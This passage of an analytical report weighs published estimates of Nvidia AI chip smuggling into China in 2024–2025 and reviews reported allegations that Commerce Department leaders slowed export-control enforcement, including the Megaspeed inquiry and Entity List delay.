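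The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first widely used estimate. Its report *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that smugglers took around 140,000 chips into China in 2024, though the number could have been anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two routes. In one, shell companies buy small lots from resellers and ship them to China. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy in bulk and send some of the chips to China.

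As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' stated stock implied that about 100,000 H100s were on sale in December 2024. CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same servers.

### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

Smugglers had brought computing power equal to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed estimate so far. Epoch, a research group that collects data on AI, gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. It measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do per second, so a B200 counts as roughly two and a half H100s. The estimate covers machines that physically entered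 China and leaves out those that Chinese companies use remotely.

Epoch calculated the total in two ways, one based on chips leaving the legitimate supply chain and the other on chips for sale inside China.

For the supply chain estimate, Epoch listed 12 allegations from 2024 and 2025, ranging from a student with six chips to the Supermicro case, with about 80,000. It left out attempts known to have failed. For example, it counts only 1,776 chips for Hao Global, although Hsu initially agreed to buy about 7,000. The list adds up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and nearly 90% of that computing power comes from Supermicro and Megaspeed.

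Epoch then made three adjustments. Some of the chips may never have reached China, so it counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion of Supermicro servers, and between none and all of 50,000 disputed Megaspeed chips. Some reports may be wrong, so it cut the total by about 20%. Finally, it assumed journalists and investigators had found only about a quarter of all smuggling. The table shows a simplified version of this calculation, using the middle of each range.

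| Step | Supermicro | Megaspeed | Other cases | Total (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged | 141,000 | 111,000 | 30,000 | 282,000 |
| Reached China, at the midpoint | 106,000 | 55,000 | 30,000 | 191,000 |
| After a 20% cut for inaccurate reports | | | | 153,000 |
| Divided by a detection rate of 25% | | | | 612,000 |

Epoch's own median for this method is about 530,000. Epoch used a Monte Carlo simulation, which picks a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results gives the range.

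Most of the width of the range comes from the detection rate. In the simplified calculation, a rate of 10% gives 1.5 million and a rate of 80% gives about 190,000, which covers nearly the whole range of 180,000 to 1.6 million that Epoch reports for this method. Epoch chose the rate partly by analogy with tax evasion, for which it uses a detection rate of about 25%, and corporate fraud, for which it uses 33%. These comparisons are reasonable, but they are not measurements of chip smuggling. Epoch also gives the upper limit of the rate as 80% in its main text but 60% in a note.

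The simplified total also depends heavily on the roughly 50,000 disputed Megaspeed chips, which are the gap between the 136,000 or more GPUs that Megaspeed imported and the roughly 86,000 that Nvidia catalogued. Nvidia later said that it had identified "substantially" all of them (Grunewald, 2026, *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). The total falls to about 430,000 if none of the disputed chips went to China and rises to about 790,000 if they all did. The second figure is so much higher because the calculation assumes that there are three undetected chips for every detected one.

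For its estimate from the Chinese market, Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 dealers, which fits a Wall Street Journal report of more than 70 distributors and a New York Times report of nearly 100 shops. It assumed a typical dealer sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. The middle of those ranges, on a logarithmic scale, is about 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips. Epoch then adjusted for smuggling that bypasses dealers, which it thinks is about 18% of the total.

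This method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents for the two years, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. A few very large dealers could account for much of the trade, and reporters are unlikely to have met them all.

Epoch averaged the two sets of simulated results, giving more weight to the supply chain method. The combined range of 290,000 to 1.6 million is narrower than either original range, which is justified only if the two methods tend to go wrong for different reasons. They do to some extent, because a bad guess about detection rates does not affect the count of dealers. But both methods depend on what journalists found, and several brokers appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the combined range.

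A newer allegation involves more chips than all 12 of Epoch's cases combined. According to Grunewald, The Information reported, citing two people who know Alice Huang, that she helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China. The allegation is unproven, Megaspeed denies smuggling, and Epoch's list may already include some of the chips. If the allegation is true and most of the chips are not on Epoch's list, either the total smuggled is higher than Epoch thought or investigators have now found well over a quarter of it.

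### Growth between 2024 and 2025

The newsletter ChinaTalk made a separate estimate after the Supermicro charges. Its *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the median at 312,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025. For 2024, it uses CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips and counts each as one H100.

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, number of chips | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 1.7 times |
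| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1,289,000) | 3 times |
| ChinaTalk, H100-equivalents | 140,000 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 2.2 times |

Epoch estimates that the number of smuggled chips grew by about two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, while their combined computing power tripled. Computing power grew faster because smugglers shifted toward Nvidia's more powerful Blackwell chips. They mostly moved H100s and H200s in 2024, but Epoch thinks that Blackwell B200s and B300s made up about half of the trade in 2025. The growth in computing power matters more for Chinese AI capabilities, while the chip count is a better measure of the work facing customs officers and compliance teams.

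Smuggling probably grew in 2025. In April the US government restricted the H20, the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies could still buy legally. The Financial Times then found that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of chips into China in about three months. The Supermicro group also allegedly began shipping B200s that April.

The size of the increase is much less certain. The ranges for the two years overlap heavily, but this matters less than it seems to, because an error in the detection rate would push both estimates in the same direction. A change in the detection rate between the years would be a bigger problem, because if investigators found a larger fraction of smuggling in 2025 than in 2024, a calculation that assumes one rate for both years would show growth that did not happen.

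News of a single case can also change the estimates substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after the Supermicro charges. The increase reflected new evidence about shipments that had already happened.

The three estimates agree fairly closely, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk starts from CNAS's figure for 2024, and Epoch took its assumptions about dealers largely from earlier CNAS work. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, also gave Epoch feedback. Epoch's quarterly figures deserve particular caution because their steady rise during 2024 is an assumption, based on dividing the year's total according to how many H100s Nvidia had produced one quarter earlier.

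### Smuggled chips as a share of the total

Smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the computing power inside China, according to Epoch's median estimate. The share is about a fifth at the low end of its range and more than half at the high end.

ChinaTalk's figures imply that smuggled chips provide only 16% of China's AI computing power, mainly because ChinaTalk also counts chips abroad that Chinese companies rent and use remotely. It puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Remote access provides just over 1 million of these, Chinese-made chips about 900,000, legal imports 460,000 and smuggling 452,000. Grunewald estimates that smuggling and remote access together provide almost half of China's total. On ChinaTalk's numbers, remote access accounts for most of that, and US rules largely permitted it at the time.

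Counting in H100-equivalents also makes smuggling look larger relative to legal imports. ChinaTalk estimates that China legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has a lot of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models. The smuggled share would be smaller if chips were measured by their usefulness for that work.

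Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch also estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If smuggled computing power tripled in a year, the smuggled share rose by about a fifth, for example from 3% to 3.6%. If it grew 2.2 times, as ChinaTalk's figures imply, the share fell slightly. The evidence is too weak to show which happened. Nvidia's output may also have grown at a different rate from the industry's.

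A rise in smuggling that only keeps pace with sales doesn't suggest that Nvidia's checks got worse or better.

### Culper's claim about Nvidia's revenue

A much larger figure comes from Culper Research, an investment firm that was betting on a fall in Nvidia's share price. In May 2026 it alleged that China drove over 20% of Nvidia's computing revenue in fiscal 2026, the year that ended in January, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*. Culper stood to make money if investors believed this, so the claim needs more careful checking than one from a disinterested source.

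Culper's 20% figure combines illegal diversion with sales to companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese customers. In August 2025, Nvidia forecast revenue of $54 billion for the next quarter, Fortune (2025) reported. If about $40 billion of that was for computing, 20% would be $8 billion. Epoch's median estimate of 280,000 chips smuggled in 2025 would be worth about $10 billion to $19 billion at the prices in the EarthMade and Aolani orders. That is $2.5 billion to $5 billion a quarter, some of which goes to server makers rather than Nvidia. So even if Culper is right, smuggling probably accounts for less than three-fifths of its figure. The rest would be mostly chips that stayed abroad for Chinese users.

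Some of Culper's evidence fits that explanation. Culper found that Megaspeed's balance sheet grew from $33 million to $3 billion during 2024, almost entirely because of $2.9 billion in refundable deposits from an unnamed source. A Chinese customer that wanted to rent servers in Malaysia might well pay a deposit like that. The 20% figure is harder to check. It is the low end of a 20% to 40% range given by a former Nvidia director whom Culper quotes, but the summary does not explain how the director calculated that range.

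Jensen Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia was "100% out of China", and a month later that its checks of data centres around the world had found no diversion. His claim about leaving China could be true of direct sales even if Culper is right about where the chips ended up. But the claim that checks found no diversion is hard to reconcile with the smuggling he acknowledged to senators in December 2026.

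Nvidia's accounts don't establish the extent of smuggling. According to Fortune, Nvidia said that customers based in the United States accounted for 99% of the revenue from controlled data centre chips that it billed to Singapore. That counters the suspicion that Singaporean front companies were buying from Nvidia directly. But Inspur's affiliate Aivres is also based in the United States, so sales to it could count towards the 99%.

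A June 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee contrasted Culper's figure with Huang's denials. The letter drew more attention to the figure but offered no new evidence for it.

### Counting chips in public records

Unlike these models, C4ADS's September 2026 study counts only chips that appear in documents. The 56 chips it found in Chinese government records from July 2025 to January 2026 cost $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. The 50 shipments it found through Southeast Asia and India were worth an average of $268,000, roughly the price of one eight-GPU server. At EarthMade prices, they would have contained fewer than 400 chips in total.

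Epoch's median for 2025 alone is 280,000 chips, so the two figures differ by a factor of hundreds. They are compatible because most smuggled chips would never appear in C4ADS's sources. Private companies in China don't publish their purchases in government procurement records. Even universities often buy restricted GPUs in large orders covering many products and vendors, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), and often through regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia products.

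The records are better evidence of who buys the chips than of how many there are. The university buyers were in six cities, including Beijing, Shanghai and Kunming, and most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports a larger search of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, of which over 540 name a specific AI chip. Those 540 records are not a count of violations, because the search begins three years before the chip controls.

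Some chips that reach Hong Kong may not stay in China. WireScreen's November 2026 analysis, *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline*, describes several Chinese companies that claim to resell restricted Nvidia chips to Russia through warehouses in Hong Kong.

National trade statistics cover much more than procurement records. According to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would produce this pattern because exporters in Malaysia have a strong reason to hide the servers, while importers in China have little, since selling restricted chips is not illegal there.

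The $3.2 billion gap is enough to buy roughly 46,000 to 91,000 chips, depending on the model. That number is plausible for one smuggling route within Epoch's total, and the calculation does not depend on smugglers being caught. But the two countries may treat goods in transit differently or record the same machines in different categories, and not every server contains AI chips.

Import figures for Malaysia alone are weaker evidence. TrendForce's *Malaysia’s April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025) reports that the country imported $6.45 billion worth of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, compared with $4.88 billion in all of 2024, and presents the surge as a sign of possible rerouting to China. But Malaysia was building dozens of data centres, so it would have imported far more GPUs even without rerouting.

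### Why known cases can rise while smuggling falls

Suppose 40 smuggling groups each move 1,000 chips in one year, and the authorities catch one group in ten. The next year, they hire more investigators and catch three in ten. Some smugglers give up, leaving 30 groups. Meanwhile, the chip maker doubles its output.

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling groups | 40 | 30 |
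| Chips smuggled | 40,000 | 30,000 |
| Chips made | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Share of output smuggled | 4% | 1.5% |
| Chance of catching a group | 10% | 30% |
| Groups caught | 4 | 9 |

The number of groups caught more than doubles, even though smuggling has fallen by a quarter and its share of output by more than half. A newspaper that counted arrests would wrongly report that smuggling was getting worse. The opposite error could occur if a government cut its enforcement budget, because cases could fall while smuggling rose.

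Something like this may have happened in Malaysia, which introduced permits for shipping US-origin AI chips in 2025. In June 2026, customs officers announced that they had seized 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport whose papers described them as "computer components", according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026). In October, Fortune published *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026), an Associated Press report of servers falsely declared as electric components. Re-exporting such servers without a permit became an offence only when the permit rule began, so the lack of similar seizures in 2024 is weak evidence of how many servers went through the airport that year.

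The US licence requirement of November 2026 for Malaysia and four other countries will have a similar effect. Some shipments will count as violations even if the chips never reach China, so the number of violations could rise in 2027 without any change in the number of chips that do.

### What would show whether smuggling is growing

The simplest improvement would be to sort cases by when the chips moved instead of when prosecutors filed charges. This would still undercount recent years, because investigators haven't yet found many of the newer schemes.

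Repeating the same measurement every year would be a better way to tell whether smuggling is growing, if the measurement doesn't depend on enforcement. Researchers could track the gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade figures, repeat CNAS's search of online marketplaces, and follow prices in China. If restricted chips became more common and cheaper relative to the official price while demand was strong, smugglers would probably be bringing in more. Random inspections of data centres would show whether the share of missing servers was rising. Inspections that follow tips are less useful for this because their results mostly reflect where the tips came from.

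Serial numbers could provide a direct estimate of the detection rate, the weakest part of Epoch's calculation. Suppose investigators recorded the serial numbers of 1,000 smuggled chips on sale in China and compared them with those from known cases. About 250 matches would suggest that the known cases cover roughly a quarter of the trade, while 700 would suggest that most smuggling has already come to light and Epoch's total is too high. The sample would have to be fairly representative, because dealers supplied by one big scheme would distort the result. Epoch could not determine even how many of the chips that the Financial Times found on sale in 2025 came from the well-known Supermicro scheme.

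The evidence for 2026 is mixed. Epoch expected that the arrests in several big cases might reduce smuggling. Culper wrote that trade records showed shipments falling substantially in the first quarter, which it attributed to the Chinese government blocking Nvidia's chips in favour of domestic ones. Culper had an interest in predicting lower sales for Nvidia, so it had a reason to emphasise the decline. However, Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under the licences available since December 2025, which leaves a lot of demand that smugglers could meet.

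Engadget's description of smuggling as "getting worse" is therefore fair for 2025 compared with 2024, at least for the number of chips. The public figures don't show that it is still getting worse in 2026, though officials may have intelligence that does.

### What the totals leave out about sellers

None of these estimates measures how well a seller checks its customers. Measuring that would require knowing how many suspicious orders each company received, how many it refused and how many it shipped anyway. Two companies could each have 10,000 of their chips smuggled, one because it ignored obvious red flags and the other because it sold a hundred times as many chips and a few skilled liars got past its checks.

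The totals also combine different kinds of failure. Half of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations comes from the Supermicro case, in which prosecutors say senior staff deceived their own compliance team. Much of the rest comes from Megaspeed, which Nvidia itself had approved. In another case, a reseller might have bought the chips from a dealer Nvidia had never heard of. Most of Epoch's total is its estimate of undetected smuggling, which cannot be attributed to any seller.

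Individual cases within the estimate are more useful for this purpose. One is a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that a broker calling himself William arranged for a Chinese electrical appliance company. The Information, as quoted by Epoch, reported that the order was so large that Nvidia's staff had to inspect the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. Epoch counts all 2,400 chips as diverted. If both accounts are right, Nvidia's rules required a visit and the chips still went to a Chinese buyer. The inspection report, if there is one, should show which building the staff visited and whose servers they saw.

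## What insiders and Congress say about the Commerce Department's own enforcement

Unlike Nvidia, BIS can demand another company's records, detain a shipment at an airport, or put a buyer on the Entity List, after which every seller needs a licence to supply it. Since November 2026, current and former officials have alleged that the Commerce Department held back from using these powers in cases involving Nvidia's chips. The department denies this. If the allegations are true, the government was responsible for part of the gap that officials have blamed on Nvidia's checks.

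### BIS's budget and staff

BIS's budget pays for writing the rules, deciding nearly 40,000 licence applications a year and enforcing both. Congress gave it $191 million for fiscal 2024 and about $235 million for fiscal 2026. By comparison, prosecutors say at least $510 million worth of Supermicro servers went to China in about three weeks of 2025.

The bureau posts about a dozen export control officers abroad. For much of the time since the chip controls began, one officer in Singapore covered Southeast Asia and Australia, with help from agents who flew in for short trips.

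In fiscal 2023 BIS completed roughly 1,500 end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer is genuine or that exported goods are where they should be. The checks covered every kind of controlled item, including machine tools and aircraft parts, and took place in some 60 countries, an average of about 25 checks per country. Malaysia has 55 data centres in operation, so 25 visits a year would cover fewer than half of them even if the inspectors looked at nothing else.

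A shortage of staff explains little about how BIS handled Megaspeed, though it could explain why BIS missed a front company with a few dozen servers. This is because by mid-2025 BIS had already opened a case on Megaspeed, asked Nvidia for records and visited the company. After that, the outcome depended mostly on senior officials.

### The halted Megaspeed inquiry

On 9 November 2026 the New York Times reported that Commerce investigators had been looking into Megaspeed for months when their work "came to a sudden halt late last year". According to the extract in Slashdot's *Commerce Dept. Chip Inquiry Was Halted After Nvidia Intervention* (2026), the halt came after Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, emailed the investigators to ask about the case.

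Teter had already telephoned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS. Weeks later, the investigators were told to clear all contact with Nvidia through Kessler, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which draws on other outlets' reporting. They were also separately ordered not to name Megaspeed in external communications.

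In August 2025 Teter emailed the agents that Kessler had given Nvidia permission to contact them. They declined to meet him and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to handle the case strictly according to the rules. The Justice Department later asked Commerce to pause its work, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Some of these events are much better documented than others.

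| Event | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce opens a case in 2024, requests Nvidia's records in May 2025 and inspects Megaspeed in June | Public statement by the Commerce and Justice departments | Singapore confirms the inspection |
| Teter telephones Kessler | Press reports | Nvidia: Teter contacted the department to give information, understand the rules and help stop illegal shipments |
| Investigators receive orders to clear Nvidia contacts through Kessler and not to name Megaspeed externally | Press reports; the department has not said who gave the first order | Kessler did not answer questions about it; BIS says all its enforcement is "strictly by the book" |
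| Teter emails the agents and cites Kessler's permission | An unnamed Commerce official | Nvidia: it consults officials to answer their questions and ask for guidance |
| Kessler tells the agents to go by the book | An unnamed Commerce official | None needed, since this account favours Kessler |
| Justice asks Commerce to pause | Unnamed people familiar with the case | Justice does not comment on continuing investigations |
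| Justice takes the lead | Public statement by both departments | None |

Nvidia's contact with the department is close to certain, because Nvidia itself explains why Teter made it. AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026) reported that a Commerce official also told Reuters about the August emails, though this may have been the same official who spoke to the Times. Nobody has published the emails or a record of the call, so what Kessler agreed to is unknown. He may have told Teter only that Nvidia could write to the agents, which it was free to do anyway.

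The Times noted that agents often talk to a company's representatives about matters involving the company. Nvidia also had a reason to contact the agents, who had asked it for sales records that May. The agents were alarmed because Teter named their superior, a political appointee. An agent who reads that a superior has approved a conversation may feel pressure to have it, even if the superior didn't intend any.

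According to the Times's sources, some officials thought that Kessler's dealings with Nvidia broke government procedure and might taint the case, so the government moved it to the Justice Department to protect it. Some of the sources added that Kessler may have caused the problem inadvertently. In this account, the contact disrupted the investigation without anyone having to order it dropped, which is more complicated than Nvidia's lawyer getting it stopped.

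The case also became more serious in one respect, because the Justice Department is conducting a criminal investigation and, unlike BIS, can prosecute. The pause is odder than the transfer, because BIS agents normally keep working with prosecutors after a case turns criminal.

The government's account does not deny that Commerce paused its work, though a denial would have been easy if the claim was false. The *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026), published on 16 November, credits Commerce's "proactive monitoring" with starting the case and praises Lutnick's leadership. Its chronology goes straight from the June inspection to the Justice Department taking the lead "following this enforcement action", with no date for the handover. The statement was meant to correct inaccurate reporting, but it does not identify which reports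 were wrong.

The instructions to the investigators may have mattered more than the emails. Both instructions could have been innocent, since a department may want one official to handle a large company to avoid conflicting answers, and agencies often keep a suspect's name confidential. But the agents needed sales records and serial numbers from Nvidia, and having to ask a political appointee first would have slowed them down. The order not to name Megaspeed could also have made it hard to ask a server maker what it had delivered there, depending on how strictly managers applied it. YAC News pointed out that the sequence of events does not prove that Teter's call led to the instruction or that the instruction changed any decision.

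The case has moved slowly. The Justice Department had announced no charges against Megaspeed by the start of December 2026, more than 17 months after the inspection. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), Singapore asked the US government for help in September 2025, the month after Teter's emails, and has complained that it got little. Prosecutors may have been protecting their evidence, or perhaps nobody was handling the request while the case moved from Commerce to the Justice Department.

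Megaspeed kept importing Nvidia hardware in the meantime. A faster criminal inquiry would not necessarily have stopped those deliveries, since companies under investigation can usually keep trading. The government's tool for stopping such deliveries was the Entity List.

### The stalled crackdown

Axios, citing high-level sources, reported on 11 November 2026 that President Trump had authorised action on 5 November, for the third time that year, against companies suspected of diverting Nvidia's chips, and that Lutnick had repeatedly stood in the way. This account of the Axios report comes from a Reuters article published by BNN Bloomberg, *Lutnick stalled Trump crackdown on diversion of Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

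Axios also described a meeting in the White House Situation Room that day. Treasury Secretary Bessent confronted Lutnick about his department's resistance to carrying out export controls, in front of the secretaries of state and defence and the US trade representative. Lutnick appeared to agree, but said he needed to check with Trump. Neither the White House nor Lutnick's spokesperson immediately replied to Reuters.

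Bessent soon backed part of this account on the record, saying that Treasury, the State Department, the Department of War and the trade representative had for months supported putting Megaspeed on the Entity List, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026). On 13 November he explained why the company had not been listed, saying, "Commerce has the pen." Three days later Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker. Trump is a close ally of Lutnick and has praised his work, so he had little reason to say this if he thought the accusation baseless. But "might" suggests he was guessing or did not want to commit himself.

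Bessent's explanation is only partly right about the procedure. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who goes on the Entity List, and a simple majority can add a company. If State, Defense and Treasury all wanted Megaspeed listed, they had three of the five votes. But Commerce chairs the committee and BIS publishes the listing, so Commerce could delay a listing without winning a vote. Committee records would show whether anyone formally proposed listing Megaspeed, and when.

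The committee can list a company without a charge or conviction if it has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to believe that the company is involved in activities contrary to US security or foreign policy interests. Investigators sometimes ask to delay a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive.

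Lutnick may have had a legitimate reason for asking to check with Trump. The president had changed direction several times on which chips Nvidia could sell to China, so a commerce secretary could reasonably want a clear order before taking action that would reduce Nvidia's sales. A president also wouldn't normally need to authorise the same crackdown three times. Either Lutnick blocked it twice, or Trump's earlier approvals were less firm than the officials who wanted a crackdown remember.

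The events of the next few weeks fit the Axios report fairly well. The rule on remote access, which Bessent's department had helped write, took effect on 19 November. Commerce put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November, 18 days after the Situation Room meeting and about 17 months after the inspection. Because the listing came so soon after the White House pushed for it, a lack of evidence or staff probably wasn't the main obstacle. But the scandal over Nvidia also broke that month, and public pressure may have persuaded officials whom Bessent had not.

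The delay fits Nvidia's claim that the government told the company it did not have to cut off Megaspeed. But the government's inaction would not excuse Nvidia if the company had other reasons to suspect diversion.

### Investigators who turned to the FBI

CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026), published on 3 December, made the broadest allegation. It reported that interference from Lutnick and others so frustrated Commerce investigators in 2025 that they began passing their inquiries to the FBI. A former official told CBS that "cases died inside Commerce". Dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China "ground virtually to a halt", according to the passages quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026).

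Lutnick's spokesperson told CBS that the allegations were "completely false", according to Raw Story's *Lutnick in hot water as new details emerge in Nvidia chip smuggling* (2026). BIS had already said in November that its enforcement was at an all-time high. That could be true overall even if chip cases had stalled, because BIS also polices exports to Russia and Iran and exports of many goods other than chips. BIS could answer the allegations much better with a monthly count of chip cases opened, closed and referred to other agencies.

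Court records offer a partial check on the allegation. They show that some chip cases continued after Lutnick took office in February 2025. BIS agents detained Hao Global's shipment in Atlanta that month, a BIS agent swore the Gatekeeper complaint later that year, and a Commerce inspector visited the Supermicro buyer's warehouse in December. The other cases that CBS's sources describe could still have been dropped, because an investigation that ends inside an agency leaves no court record. The cases that continued may also have been those in which federal prosecutors were already involved and could keep them going.

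The FBI's involvement in recent cases is weaker evidence. An FBI official spoke when the Justice Department announced Greg Lui's arrest, but the bureau has long investigated export crimes with BIS and customs agents. Confirming the story would require knowing which cases Commerce staff referred to the FBI, when they did so, and whether their managers had refused to pursue them.

The FBI can help convict smugglers, but moving a case there also has a drawback, because only BIS can impose the EAR's civil penalties, which do not require proof of wilfulness. If dozens of cases really moved, careless sellers may have benefited more than smugglers did.

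Two weeks earlier, CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026) reported related complaints from former employees, who described "chaos" and "micromanaging" under Lutnick as well as failures to act on evidence of smuggling. A badly run department might neglect smuggling cases even if nobody wanted to protect Nvidia or its customers. If every decision has to go through the secretary's office, many will wait there. New management could fix that bottleneck, while deliberate obstruction would call for rules that keep political appointees out of individual cases.

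### Chips sold with the government's approval

In a licensed sale, the government knows who the buyer is before the chips leave, because the seller's application lists the buyer, end user, goods and quantity. BIS can consult the departments of State, Defense and Energy before it decides. For the H200, BIS's January 2026 rule also requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the seller to certify that the buyer has adequate security procedures. Shipments to China cannot exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

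The House Foreign Affairs Committee says the government approved sales of at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to the Chinese military. That is about twice the number Epoch AI estimates smugglers took to China in 2024 and 2025 combined.

The committee's figure of 879,000 chips is hard to interpret without knowing which models it covers. Grunewald estimates that about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China under licence, which is less than 5% of that total. Most of the committee's chips must therefore be other models, such as the much weaker H20, or else the committee counted chips that Commerce had approved but Nvidia had not delivered. On ChinaTalk's figures, an H20 has about 15% of the computing power of an H100, so 879,000 H20s would equal about 131,000 H100s, or a fifth of what Epoch estimates smugglers had brought in by the end of 2025. The same number of H200s would exceed Epoch's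 estimate.

"Linked to the Chinese military" may also cover a lot of ordinary business. In January 2025, the Pentagon added Tencent to its list of what it calls Chinese military companies. Tencent owns China's most popular messaging app and is one of the country's largest buyers of AI chips. Being on the list does not in itself prevent a company from buying American chips. If the committee relied on the list, sales to a few internet companies could make up much of the total. The approvals would be far harder to defend if the buyers were weapons laboratories.

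The sales raise questions about the government's vetting at least as much as Nvidia's. Nvidia would be at fault if it knew about a buyer's military work and left it out of a licence application, since the EAR forbid false or misleading statements to BIS. If Nvidia disclosed that work and BIS approved the sale anyway, the government made an informed policy decision. The licence files would show whether Nvidia disclosed it.

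The Information has reported that the department rushed H200 licences. A hurried review would make BIS's approval weaker evidence that a buyer was suitable. The government also has a financial interest in these sales, because Trump announced in December 2025 that it would take 25% of the proceeds. That does not prove that anyone approved a bad buyer for money, but it puts an agency that is supposed to refuse doubtful sales in an awkward position.

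### How far the accounts support each other

Dozens of articles describe interference at Commerce, but they rely on far fewer original reports. Stanciuc, Slashdot and YAC News all draw on the Times's account of the Megaspeed inquiry, and Stanciuc's outlet said it had not verified the story. Public Trust Tracker lists 78 sources in its file on the case but warns that most of the account comes from unnamed officials.

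The Times, Axios, Reuters and CBS each did their own reporting, mostly on different events, so they don't confirm each other's details. But they all describe enforcement staff or other departments wanting to go further against suspected diversion, and Commerce's political leaders slowing them down. Together, the reports make this pattern more likely than any one of them would, though their agreement would count for less if the same few officials spoke to several outlets, which readers cannot check.

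The people who talk to reporters about this also have interests of their own. Investigators usually dislike losing a case to another agency, and former employees may have left on bad terms. The Straits Times' *US Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify to Congress in Nvidia scandal* (2026) places Bessent and Lutnick on opposite sides of a dispute within the administration between officials who want tighter limits on China and those who want more trade. Nearly all of these accounts appeared within a month of the news about Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, when everyone who had handled Megaspeed had a reason to show that somebody else had been too lenient.

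The denials also have weaknesses. "Strictly by the book" leaves open whether Commerce paused its work and who told the agents to go through Kessler. "Completely false" is clearer, but it does not specify which part of a long report is wrong and includes no figures in reply.

Partisanship only partly explains the pressure on Lutnick. Some of the strongest came from Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee. Scott called Lutnick's withdrawal from a planned hearing "troubling and potentially telling", according to *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). A senator gains little by embarrassing his own party's administration, so this suggests that Scott took the allegations seriously, though it is not evidence that they are true.

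Commerce's leaders likely delayed the listing of Megaspeed. Bessent has said so under his own name, and the listing came soon after the White House intervened. Nvidia's contact with Kessler likely disrupted the investigation. The claim that dozens of other cases were dropped is plausible but much less certain. There is no public evidence that Lutnick or Kessler acted to help Nvidia or Megaspeed.

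### Where the inquiries stand

Lutnick agreed in November to testify at a public hearing of the Senate Banking Committee on 10 December, then withdrew. Scott threatened to compel him to appear and ordered Nvidia, Megaspeed and Supermicro to preserve their documents. On 2 December the committee announced that Lutnick would instead give a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December (Stanciuc, 2026, *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*). A White House official denied that the White House had issued guidance preventing him from testifying.

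The interview will be closed to the public. The Commerce Department has said that the transcript "will be made public swiftly thereafter", according to The Straits Times, with Scott setting the terms. A closed interview may produce more information than a hearing, where each senator usually gets only a few minutes and many use them for speeches. But the public will depend on the transcript being complete, and parts about the criminal investigation may well stay secret.

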